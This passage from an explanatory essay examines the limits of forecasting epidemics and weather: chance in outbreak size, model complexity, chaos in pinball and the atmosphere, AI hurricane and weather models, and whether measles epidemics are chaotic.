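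| How the model filled the missing week | Average skill |
|---|---|
| Left blank | 0.368 |
| Estimate from Google searches | 0.402 |
| Eventual official figure | 0.442 |

The gain from perfect knowledge was about as large as the gap between first and eleventh place in a CDC challenge with 30 models, and the search estimates provided nearly half of it. But much of the gain was in the "one-week-ahead" forecast, where the version with perfect knowledge already had the answer. The gain was smaller for each week further ahead, and small for forecasts of the season's start and peak. In December and early January, when influenza usually rises fastest, the search estimates sometimes made the short-term forecasts worse.

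This limit applies to one model and one missing week of doctor visits. No published study appears to have given forecasters a complete list of current infections in a real epidemic, because nobody has had such a list. Simulated epidemics, discussed in the next section, come closer to providing one.

A simple calculation shows roughly how long such a list would stay useful. Suppose people who need hospital care are admitted one, two or three weeks after infection, in equal numbers. The table shows what share of future admissions would come from people already on the list.

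| Weeks ahead | Infections steady | Infections doubling weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 43% |
| 3 | 33% | 14% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The list becomes less useful faster in a surge, because new infections soon outnumber the old ones. It would also become less useful faster for forecasts of cases than for forecasts of hospital admissions, because people usually test positive before they reach a hospital.

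A complete list of current infections would also show how fast the epidemic was growing. The forecaster could then extend the trend beyond three weeks with much less error than today's forecasts, as long as the reproduction number, R, stayed the same. So the list might make forecasts of admissions very accurate for a week or two and noticeably better for a few weeks after that. To forecast further ahead, the forecaster would need to know what will change R.

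### Data about the future

Some data available now can help predict changes in R. Genetic sequences can reveal a fast-growing variant while it is still rare, and blood tests can show how many people remain susceptible. Osthus and colleagues suggest adding data on influenza strains and vaccination to improve on their limit. A superintelligence might gain more from these kinds of data than from another measure of how many people are ill today.

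Other data concern what people plan to do. School calendars, flight bookings and event tickets give evidence of future contacts, and governments often prepare restrictions before announcing them. McDonald and colleagues left holidays and public health orders out of their models, and none of the other tests above measured how much information about plans improves forecasts. Human forecasters responded quickly to Germany's partial lockdown, which suggests that such information can help.

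A forecaster with access to government files could learn about a decision that ministers had made but not announced. But if ministers will decide next month based on that month's admissions, the files can't contain the decision yet, and the forecaster has to predict both the admissions and the response. Private plans are uncertain for the same reason. A concert ticket is good evidence that someone plans to spend an evening in a crowd, but the organisers may cancel if the hospitals fill up first.

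## How much of an outbreak is decided by chance?

Chance can decide whether a handful of infections dies out or becomes an epidemic. Once thousands of people are infected, chance has much less effect on the total number of cases, because lucky and unlucky events mostly cancel out. This is easiest to see by imagining a forecaster who knows the reproduction number, R, exactly but can't tell which patients will infect others.

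### A small outbreak with a known R

Suppose one infected traveller arrives in a town where R is 0.9. Each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so the outbreak will end by itself, but its final size depends on chance.

Call the average final size *m*, counting the traveller. The traveller infects R people on average, and each of them starts a smaller outbreak with the same odds as the first. So *m* = 1 + R*m*, which gives

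$$m = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

When R is 0.9, the average is 10 cases.

The variance of the final size, *V*, has two parts. The smaller outbreaks each vary, which adds R*V* on average. The number of people the traveller infects also varies. If that number has variance σ², and each extra person leads to *m* more cases on average, this adds σ²*m*². So *V* = R*V* + σ²*m*², and dividing by *m*² gives

$$\frac{V}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-R}$$

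The last step is to find σ². Suppose patients infect others at a constant rate while infectious, and recover or enter isolation at another constant rate. Then σ² is R + R². The first term comes from luck in whom a patient meets and infects, and the second comes from some patients staying infectious longer than others. The squared coefficient of variation, which is the square of the spread (standard deviation) divided by the mean, is therefore

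$$\mathrm{CV}^2 = \frac{R(1+R)}{1-R}$$

| R | Average final size | Spread ÷ average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.414 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14 |

At R = 0.9, the standard deviation of outbreak size is about 41 cases, four times the average. More than half of these outbreaks stop at the first case, while about one in 50 exceeds 100 cases. A forecaster who knew only R could give the correct odds without being able to predict how large a particular outbreak would be.

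Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, used this model to work out when an outbreak's final size is predictable. Drake counted a forecast as reliable if the standard deviation of the final size was smaller than its mean. Few outbreaks meet this benchmark, because it requires R to be below 0.414, which means that patients must recover or enter isolation at more than 2.41 times the rate at which they infect others.

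Drake also calculated how much outbreak size varies when R starts above 1 and health workers bring it down to 0.5 after a delay, roughly as they did with SARS in 2003. In both examples, the spread in sizes exceeded the average size however short the delay, and it grew as the delay lengthened. Other features of an outbreak may be easier to predict than its size. Drake cites meningitis in West Africa, where the timing of yearly outbreaks was highly predictable but their size varied greatly.

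The exact threshold depends on how much patients differ. If each were expected to infect the same number of people, σ² would equal R, and at R = 0.9 the spread would be 3 times the average. With strong superspreading, where a few patients cause most infections, it could be 9 or 10 times the average. Small outbreaks are therefore hard to predict even without superspreading.

### Why large epidemics are more predictable

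If 100 infected travellers start independent outbreaks in 100 different towns, all with R at 0.9, the average total is 1,000 cases. Because variances add, the spread of the total grows only by the square root of 100, from 41 cases for one traveller to 414. That is 41% of the average, a tenth of the percentage for one traveller. With 10,000 travellers it would be 4%.

Errors in R don't shrink this way, because they affect every town. If R is really 0.92, the average outbreak has 12.5 cases, and a forecast based on 0.9 is too low by a fifth, however many travellers there are. As the number of travellers rises from 100 to 10,000, the wrong value of R overtakes chance as the larger source of error.

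When R is above 1, an outbreak can grow large, but it may still die out early. *Quantum-like approaches unveil the intrinsic limits of predictability in compartmental models* (Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard result that the probability of *n* initial cases all failing to start an epidemic is (1/R)ⁿ. With R = 2, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out half the time, while one that starts with ten does so about once in a thousand. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports that small errors in a forecaster's inputs matter most when R is close to 1, except for diseases with strong superspreading, where forecasts are most sensitive at a higher R.

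The same constant-rate model shows how much chance matters once an epidemic is under way. As long as R holds steady and plenty of people remain susceptible, the spread in the number of people infected at a later date, divided by the average, never exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{R+1}{R-1}}$$

where *n* is the number of people infected now.

| Infected now | R = 1.1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 458% | 173% |
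| 100 | 46% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 1.7% |

In the CDC's national influenza forecasts of late 2026, the top of the range was nearly four times the bottom. In a country with many thousands of infections, luck in who infects whom could not produce a range that wide, even with strong superspreading. Most of the width must come from uncertainty about R, how it will change, and reporting. Chance in transmission therefore leaves a lot of room for better forecasts at the national level.

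Forecasts for small places have less room to improve. If hospital admissions occur independently, a forecaster who knows that a county's expected number for next week is exactly 20 will still typically miss the actual count by 4 or 5, or about 22%.

Chance events such as a cold spell, a new variant or a close vote on restrictions can also change R across a whole country at once, and their effects don't average out even when there are many infections.

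### Estimates for SARS and COVID-19

*Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty* (2023) estimated the role of chance in real epidemics. Penn, Laydon and colleagues fitted a more realistic branching model to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, with each infected person starting a new branch of cases. They then held the transmission rates fixed and calculated how differently the same epidemic could have gone.

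With transmission at the top of the estimated range, the outbreak could have died out or grown to more than six times its actual size. It would have reached about its actual size at worst if transmission was at the bottom of the range. The factor of six therefore reflects both luck and a pessimistic assumption about transmission.

Chance mattered less once the outbreak was under way. Penn and colleagues also made a forecast from day 60, knowing the number of infections so far. Adding chance to their uncertainty about transmission made the forecast range 1.3 times as wide. Chance still had a meaningful effect, but most of the range came from uncertainty about transmission.

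A similar calculation for COVID-19 in the UK used only what researchers largely knew by 16 March 2020. By that date the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many deaths as it did. Even if all transmission had stopped the next day, the eventual toll could have been 2.5 times the actual number, because many people might already have caught the virus.

Penn and colleagues note that chance plays a smaller role if R stays well above 1, in line with the table above. But they argue that R rarely stays that high in real epidemics, because immunity, caution and restrictions push it back towards 1. They also show that uncertainty carries over from one wave to the next. In one simulated epidemic, the second wave had fewer expected infections than the first but a larger variance.

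Penn and colleagues' model treats infected people as independent and assumes that anyone can meet anyone. Real contact networks limit where a virus can spread, which probably makes outbreaks less variable than the model suggests. The model also leaves out cultural and behavioural differences, which could make outbreaks more variable. They acknowledge both problems but don't estimate which has the larger effect.

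### Could a superintelligence track individuals?

One objection is that "chance" here partly means ignorance about individuals. The limit applies to a forecaster who knows everything about the population as a whole, such as the infection rate, but nothing about particular people, an assumption Drake described in an earlier essay, *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (2005). A superintelligence might know that the infected traveller lives alone and works from home.

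The formula for σ², the variance in how many people a patient infects, shows roughly how much this could help. In the constant-rate model with R at 0.9, σ² is 1.71, of which 0.81, or 47%, comes from differences in how long patients stay infectious. A forecaster who knew each patient's infectious period in advance could remove that share. With strong superspreading, differences between patients might account for 90% of the variance. *Deep learning framework for predicting stochastic take-off and die-out of early spreading* (He and Jia, 2025) cites studies in which 10% to 20% of people with COVID-19 caused 80% of onward infections. If the causes of such differences could be measured, such as viral load or a job in a crowded room, much of what looks like chance would be predictable.

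This works best for patients who are already infected. To predict the fifth round of transmission, the forecaster would need to know who will be infected in the fourth, which depends on many small events that have not happened yet. Whether a cough infects a passenger may depend on air currents and where people happen to sit.

Holme and Takaguchi (2014), in *Time evolution of predictability of epidemics on networks*, tested part of the objection by simulating outbreaks in networks of 2,500 people. They paused each outbreak at every step and restarted it 1,000 times from exactly the same state. The variation in final size across the 1,000 runs is therefore the uncertainty that remains for a forecaster who knows the whole network, who is infected and when each person caught the disease.

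The standard deviation of the final outbreak size was largest early on and then shrank exponentially or faster, so these outbreaks became easier to predict as they went on. This is partly because an outbreak that has ended has a known size. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that predictability decreases over time, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, also describes the result as a decay of predictability.

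Holme and Takaguchi also compared this forecaster with one who knew only how many people were infected or had recovered. Knowing each person's state rarely helped much. It helped most in the middle of some outbreaks, when a forecaster who knew only the number currently infected could not tell a growing outbreak from one that was nearly over.

This is evidence against only one version of the objection. Everyone in the simulations was equally infectious, so knowing who was infected revealed only that person's place in the network. A superintelligence with data on people's health and plans would know more than the forecaster in this experiment.

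To test what better analysis could add, He and Jia trained neural networks on simulated outbreaks to predict, from the early pattern of who infected whom, whether an outbreak would take off or die out. They compared these networks with a simple rule that sounds an alarm once cases pass a threshold of 5, 15 or 25. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a method gives a higher risk to an outbreak that takes off than to one that dies out. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

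The next table uses the best of the three thresholds for each disease and network. "Early" means after 5 time steps for measles and 10 for COVID-19, and "later" means after twice as many.

| Simulated outbreak | Threshold, early | Best AI, early | Threshold, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, social contacts | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Measles, air travel | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| COVID-19, social contacts | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
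| COVID-19, air travel | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The AI provided about as much improvement as waiting twice as long and counting cases, which would be valuable in a real outbreak, where early action matters most. The AI also improved with more time, reaching 0.92 to 0.98 at the later point. But these were simulations in which it could see the whole chain of transmission, and in real outbreaks the first cases usually go unnoticed.

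The objection is therefore partly right, but a forecaster would have to collect detailed data on many people before knowing which of them would matter.

### Why a peak is hard to date in advance

Forecasters struggle to predict the peak of even a large epidemic, where individual luck averages out. Castro, Ares and colleagues argue in *Predictability* (2020) that no one can predict the date of a peak with certainty.

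In one model of Spain's first COVID-19 lockdown, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another, either because they do essential work or because they stop complying. The epidemic peaks early only if few enough people leave. Otherwise it slows down for a while and then grows again. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown doesn't show that a peak is coming.

Their formula shows how little we can learn from the early data. In one example, each day 6.2% of people enter confinement and 0.7% of those confined leave, and the epidemic keeps growing. If only 0.2% left each day, it would peak after about two months. The table compares the number of active cases in the two versions.

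| Days after lockdown begins | Extra cases if 0.7% leave |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.6% |
| 18 | 8% |
| 60 | 2.6 times as many |
| 90 | 6 times as many |

After a week the two epidemics are almost identical, and no country counts infections accurately enough to tell them apart. By the time the difference is obvious, the stricter version has already peaked.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 and found a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, but this is weak evidence against their forecast, because the model described the looser rules in place before Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. Even after the peak, their estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

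Castro and colleagues report that the uncertainty persisted even with perfect, computer-generated data. Their test supports a somewhat weaker claim, because their statistical method still allowed for random errors in the counts. A perfect reasoner who knew that both the model and the data were exact could work out the rates from the curve. In real epidemics neither is exact, so the uncertainty remains in practice.

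This limit comes from ignorance rather than chance. Castro and colleagues suggest that mobile phone data could show how well people comply with a lockdown. A superintelligence might use such data to tell the two versions apart much sooner, but it would still have to predict whether people would keep complying.

Chance makes peaks uncertain too. Rojas-Venegas and colleagues fixed all the rates in a simulated epidemic and found that the number of infections was hardest to predict around the peak. Forecasts of the peak itself became substantially less uncertain only as it approached. But the simulated population had only 100 people, so chance mattered far more than it would in a city.

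*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that the turning points of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto became detectable 5 to 10 days after they happened. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of final outbreak size for Zika in Brazil stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Both papers used simple curve fitting, so a better forecaster might have noticed the turns sooner.

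### Regular patterns and changing conditions

Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, looked for limits on prediction without assuming any model of how a disease spreads. They used permutation entropy, which measures how much the pattern of ups and downs in a time series varies.

For example, take the weekly counts 3, 5, 8, 6, 4 and 7, and look at each run of three weeks. The first run, 3, 5, 8, rises throughout. The second, 5, 8, 6, has its highest value in the middle. The third, 8, 6, 4, falls throughout, and the fourth, 6, 4, 7, has its lowest value in the middle. Three different numbers can appear in six possible orders, and this series contains four of them, once each. The entropy is

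$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_i p_i \log p_i = \frac{\log 4}{\log 6} \approx 0.77$$

where *pᵢ* is the share of runs with each order. Scarpino and Petri define predictability as 1 − *H*, which is 0.23 here. A series that always rises uses one order and scores 1. A long random series uses all six equally and scores close to 0.

The researchers applied this measure to decades of weekly reports on nine diseases in US states, including measles, influenza and polio. Most diseases were fairly predictable over periods about as long as a single outbreak, but predictability fell for every disease over longer periods. They call this decline an entropy barrier and argue that accurate forecasts beyond a single outbreak may be impossible.

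Epidemics can become harder to predict when conditions change. After the United States introduced a measles vaccine, for instance, cases followed a new, less predictable pattern. A forecaster who had learned the old pattern from decades of data would have been misled by it.

The barrier applies to forecasts based on past counts alone. A forecaster who knew when vaccination would begin could have expected the measles pattern to change, so the result doesn't show that a superintelligence with other information would face the same limit.

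The finding that single outbreaks are predictable should also be read with caution. Permutation entropy ignores the size of each change, so a wave that peaks at 1,000 cases scores the same as one that peaks at 100,000. It also gives little weight to turning points. If cases rise for ten weeks and then fall for ten, only one of the 18 three-week runs has the peak in the middle, so the series looks regular even if nobody could have predicted the turn. This may be why Scarpino and Petri's result is more encouraging than the hubs' record.

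### New variants

Even in a large epidemic, chance affects whether a new variant survives. Viruses mutate through copying errors, and occasionally a mutation helps a virus spread. The new variant usually begins in one person, so it can easily disappear. Under the constant-rate model, a variant with an R of 1.5 dies out two times in three. The same helpful mutation may therefore appear several times before it spreads widely.

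When many people are infected, mutations happen so often that a successful variant may be almost certain to appear eventually, but the date is much harder to predict. Suppose that successful variants take hold at random, on average once every 26 weeks. The chance of at least one taking hold is 98% over the next two years but only 14% over the next four weeks. A hub forecaster who expects no new variant this month will therefore usually be right, but will be badly wrong when one arrives.

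The spread of a variant is easier to forecast once it has infected a few thousand people. Suppose a variant causes 1% of infections, and the ratio of its infections to all others doubles every week. The ratio rises from 1 to 99 to 16 to 99 after four weeks, so the variant then causes 14% of infections. After seven weeks it causes 56%. A forecaster who is wrong about the starting share by a factor of two will be wrong about when the variant becomes dominant by only a week. The total number of infections remains harder to predict, because it also depends on immunity and behaviour.

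A superintelligence could probably judge better than people which mutations would help a virus evade immunity, perhaps by using laboratory tests and models of viral proteins. Health agencies could then watch for those mutations before a variant appears. That would narrow the list of likely variants, but the date and place of the first successful infection would still depend heavily on chance. Most of the models in this section assume that the virus doesn't change, so they leave out new variants.

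### Can a computer work out the odds?

When chance prevents certainty, a forecaster can still try to calculate probabilities. Shapiro and Delgado-Eckert (2010) show in *Finding the probability of infection in an SIR network is NP-hard* that calculating them exactly can be impractical even with complete information.

Suppose a forecaster has a map of everyone's contacts and knows the probability that each contact would transmit the disease. The forecaster wants to know the probability that Ana will catch it from the first patient, either directly or through other people. Ana gets infected if a chain of contacts that transmit the disease connects her to the first patient. The obvious method is to list every combination of contacts that do and do not transmit, then add up the probabilities of the combinations that contain such a chain. With only 100 contacts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or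 about 10³⁰.

Shapiro and Delgado-Eckert point out that this is the same problem as finding the chance that a message gets through a network of unreliable cables, which engineers already knew to be NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, and if they are right, a superintelligence couldn't find one either. The expected total number of infections is also NP-hard to calculate.

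The result limits forecasters much less than it seems, because they don't need exact answers. They can simulate the outbreak many times and count how often Ana gets infected. If the true probability is 0.3, 10,000 simulations will typically estimate it to within half a percentage point. Under the Brier score, an error of that size adds about 0.00002 to the expected penalty, compared with 0.21 from chance. Simulation is unreliable mainly for very rare events, because a one-in-a-million outcome may not appear in 10,000 runs.

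Other approximations are even faster. Boudreau and St-Onge (2026), in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*, calculate the range of likely case counts with little or no simulation. They group people by age instead of tracking each person's contacts. In a test based on California's population, with R at 1.5 and about 100 initial infections, their results closely matched those of ordinary simulations.

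The harder task is to get the map of contacts in the first place, since many of next week's meetings haven't been arranged yet.

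## How does chaos limit prediction?

Chaotic systems are hard to predict even though nothing in them happens by chance. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so two copies that start almost alike soon behave quite differently. A forecaster who knows the rules perfectly still can't predict far ahead without also knowing the starting state almost perfectly.

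The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the rate at which a small difference grows. An error that starts at δ reaches about δe^(λt) after time *t*. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the longest useful horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Suppose errors double every day, so their growth rate λ is about 0.69 per day, and the user can tolerate an error 1,000 times the starting one. The forecast then lasts about 10 days. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the instruments adds only 3.3 days, so the forecast's length grows logarithmically with precision. Better reasoning can remove mistakes in the forecaster's model, but it can't change λ, which is a property of the system.

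The formula applies only while errors are small. Once a weather forecast is as far from the truth as a random day from the same season, its error stops growing. The forecaster can still give useful odds from past frequencies, such as how often it rains in January.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) works out the limit on prediction for a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *a* of 2 cm. The gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm.

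Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly to one side of a disk's centre, and its path would pass the centre at a distance *b*. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = *a* sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance d*b* to the side, hits at an angle that differs by dθ = d*b*/(*a* cos θ). The bounce doubles this difference, so the two paths separate at an angle of 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

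$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{a\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{a}\,db = 5\,db$$

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, so 12 bounces multiply it by at least 244 million. An initial error the size of an atom, about a tenth of a nanometre, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that the forecaster expected to hit the middle of a disk might miss it.

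The table shows how many bounces it takes for the error to reach 2 cm if it grows exactly fivefold each time.

| Initial error | Bounces |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by 4.3 bounces, whatever the initial precision. Going from a ruler's precision to atomic precision, a ten-millionfold improvement, extends it by only ten bounces.

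For a steel ball of about 80 grams, the uncertainty principle alone would allow roughly 22 bounces to be predicted. Heninger overstates this quantum limit, arguing that the ball's position can't be fixed more finely than the size of an atom without making its velocity less certain. Heat is a more practical obstacle, since it makes the atoms on the surfaces of the ball and disks vibrate. But even the enormous gain in precision that quantum mechanics allows would raise the limit only from 12 bounces to 22, because the number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of the precision.

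The limit applies to predicting the whole sequence of bounces from the launch. Someone watching the game can measure the ball again after each bounce and always know roughly what comes next. According to Heninger, good players also keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table by catching it on the flippers and aiming for ramps, where its path is predictable.

### Why two weeks for the weather?

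Weather is the best-tested case of chaos, because forecasters make and check new predictions every day. Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in whose early computer model of the atmosphere errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

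The formula above implies that fine enough measurements could extend a forecast to any length, but the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this doesn't hold for the atmosphere. Small weather features change faster than large ones. An error about a gust can spoil the forecast of a thundercloud within an hour or so, while an error about a storm system takes days to spread across a continent. Instruments that capture features half as large as before therefore extend the forecast only by the time an error takes to spread from the new smallest scale to the old one, and that time gets shorter with each improvement.

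A simplified version shows why this leads to a fixed limit. Suppose errors take five days to spread from the scale of a large storm to the whole weather pattern, and that each halving of scale takes 63% as long as the one before, which is the ratio in the standard theory of turbulence. The total time is

$$5\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1-0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

The first five terms add up to 12.2 days and the first ten to 13.4. Even perfect measurement down to the smallest eddy would never extend the forecast past 13.5 days.

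Later work has revised the estimate somewhat. Vonich and Hakim cite a critique that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for real weather, an omission Lorenz later acknowledged. They also cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In detailed simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them. Ensembles of weather forecasts, which average out some of the random error, have shown skill up to about 23 days ahead.

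### What AI has gained within the limit

AI has improved hurricane forecasts considerably. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts a storm's position and strength up to five days ahead, well inside the two-week limit, so the improvement shows how much of the error within that limit was avoidable, not whether the limit has moved.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that predicts the track, strength and size of tropical cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. The abstract of the scientific paper on the model, quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, reports a similar advantage with 2025 storms included.

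The gain came mostly from making better use of information that other forecasters could also have used, not from finer measurements. The model learned from decades of weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It works with data on a grid of 28 km squares, far coarser than the grids of the specialised models that meteorologists had thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength. Its developers do not fully understand how it predicts strength from such coarse data.

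The model also did well in live use. The NHC's official evaluation of the 2025 season compared it with the centre's own forecasts (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

| | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Google slightly better up to 3 days ahead | Google better from 2 to 5 days ahead |
| Strength | About level, with the NHC ahead at 12 hours and 4 days | Google the best single model up to 2 days ahead, regional hurricane models better after that |

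This comparison probably understates what the AI added. In 2025 the NHC used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time, so its forecasters could consult Google's predictions before issuing their own. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, which formed before Google's model was available.

Other comparisons overstate the model's advantage. TechSpot (2025) reported preliminary figures showing that the model's five-day track error averaged 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the GFS, the US government's main global model. But the GFS was among the worst track models in the Atlantic that year, and the NHC's own five-day error averaged 162.

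Google's lead on tracks grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September, Google's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days. On storm strength, Google was only about level with the NHC, and a method that combines and corrects several models did best. Part of the gap on tracks exists because the NHC deliberately accepts slightly larger errors to keep its forecasts from jumping around every six hours. Google's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, were the most accurate available but at first shifted erratically from one run to the next.

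In October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models had it heading for Louisiana (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, since someone can usually find one that suits any model, but this model also did better on average over the season.

Researchers at the University at Albany have since tested the model independently on 385 tropical cyclones worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026 and published the results in *Geophysical Research Letters*. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), the model beat the US government's hurricane models at every horizon from one to five days, and beyond one day it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. It predicted rapid intensification, an increase in a storm's winds of at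 least 35 miles per hour within a day, at least as reliably as existing tools and with fewer false alarms.

The Albany team also found that the model tended to underestimate how strong storms would become, did better in some oceans than others, and gave ranges that were too narrow. Many COVID-19 forecasting teams also gave ranges that were too narrow. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports small but consistent improvements over the previous model in forecasting storms' track and strength. It also reports that the new model's ranges were generally even narrower relative to its errors, possibly because the larger model had fitted its training storms too closely. One modest upgrade is too little evidence that hurricane forecasts are nearing their limit.

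### Has AI moved the limit itself?

Vonich and Hakim argue that the atmosphere may be predictable for a month or more. They used GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind weather model, to test whether any plausible starting state would have produced a good long forecast.

The researchers ran GraphCast forward from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given moment in 2020. They compared the forecast with what actually happened, calculated how a small change to each starting value would have altered the error, and adjusted the values to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones. The final adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in measurements of the atmosphere.

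The researchers did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days on average, and the smallest improvement was 77%. In 61 cases they extended the method to 32 days. Those forecasts met a common standard of practical usefulness for 27.5 days and still showed some skill at 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have produced a useful forecast for so long.

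The method can't produce a forecast today because it uses the weather that followed to find a good starting state. Vonich and Hakim describe their result as proof that such states exist, and leave open whether anyone could identify them in time to make a forecast.

Hindsight also makes the result weaker evidence about the real atmosphere, because chaos makes a model easy to steer. Small differences in GraphCast double about once a day, so a tiny change at the start grows about 16,000-fold in two weeks. Someone who knows the right answer can use that sensitivity to steer the model toward it. Similarly, a patient programmer with a recording of thirty pinball bounces could find a simulated launch that hits the disks in the same order, even if the simulated disks were slightly the wrong size, but that wouldn't mean anyone could have predicted the game.

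To test how much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Four days into the forecast, error was 21% lower on average, compared with 62% lower in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. So the adjustments partly corrected the estimate of the atmosphere and partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. The 21% may understate the real correction, since Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted values. Vonich and Hakim's earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not.

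Another objection is that GraphCast can't properly test Lorenz's argument. The version Vonich and Hakim used divides the world into squares about 110 km wide, so it doesn't represent the small, fast features that Lorenz thought would spoil the forecast. They reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which does contain those features, so perhaps small errors affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz believed. This may be true, but the match supports it only if it didn't come from steering.

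They also considered whether their method had just found quirks of the neural network, much as imperceptible changes to a photograph can make an AI misidentify it. But they point out that the average adjustment made physical sense, because it strengthened tropical air circulation, which weather balloon measurements suggest the standard reconstruction underestimates.

Much of the gain seems to have needed hindsight. Adjustments tailored to the weather that followed had cut the ten-day error by 86%. When the researchers instead added the same average adjustment to every starting state, error over 30 days fell by only 1% to 2%. The limit may well lie beyond two weeks, but no one has yet shown how to make daily weather forecasts that reach a month ahead.

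### Are epidemics chaotic?

Measles before vaccination is the most studied case. Survivors of measles are immune for life, so a large epidemic leaves few susceptible children, and another can't occur until enough new children have been born. Transmission also rises when schools open and falls during the holidays. In simple models, these two effects can combine to produce a regular cycle, often with a large epidemic every second year. If the seasonal changes are strong enough, the model becomes chaotic, and a small difference in the number of susceptible children this year can change which later years have large epidemics.

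In 1990 Olsen and Schaffer compared such models with historical records and concluded that measles epidemics were inherently chaotic, whereas chickenpox was closer to a yearly cycle with noise. Sugihara and May published a test of the same idea that year. Forecasts of a chaotic disease should become less accurate the further ahead they reach, whereas forecasts of a regular cycle obscured only by counting errors should be about as accurate several months ahead as one month ahead. Accuracy fell for measles in New York and stayed roughly level for chickenpox.

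This test can mislead, because random shocks that build up over time also make distant forecasts worse. In the models, seasonal changes large enough to cause chaos often produced such deep troughs between epidemics that the virus would have died out in a real city. Bolker and Grenfell found in 1993 that chaos was less likely in models with more realistic age groups and school terms.

In 1998 Ellner and colleagues estimated that the Lyapunov exponent for measles was close to zero overall, on the border between stability and chaos. But it varied with the state of the epidemic, so small errors grew quickly at some times and shrank at others. Knowing which phase the epidemic was in would therefore help a forecaster.

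Measles patterns also varied by place. In 2016, Dalziel and colleagues compared historical epidemics in 80 American and British cities and found regular cycles in Britain but irregular, apparently chaotic ones in the United States. They traced the contrast to a small difference in how long transmission stayed low in summer. Earn and colleagues had shown in 2000 that one simple model could produce both regular and irregular patterns as birth and vaccination rates changed. So measles was probably chaotic in some places and periods, but the decades of case counts are too imperfect to determine exactly where.

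Testing COVID-19 or influenza for chaos in the same way would be difficult because new variants keep changing the conditions. But the chaos researchers debated in measles mainly concerns the size and timing of epidemics months or years ahead, while the hubs forecast up to four weeks ahead. If small errors doubled every six months, they would grow by only 11% over four weeks, far too little to explain why forecasts missed the growth of the Delta or Omicron waves. Chaos may matter more for a hospital system planning several winters ahead.

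### When better estimates pay well
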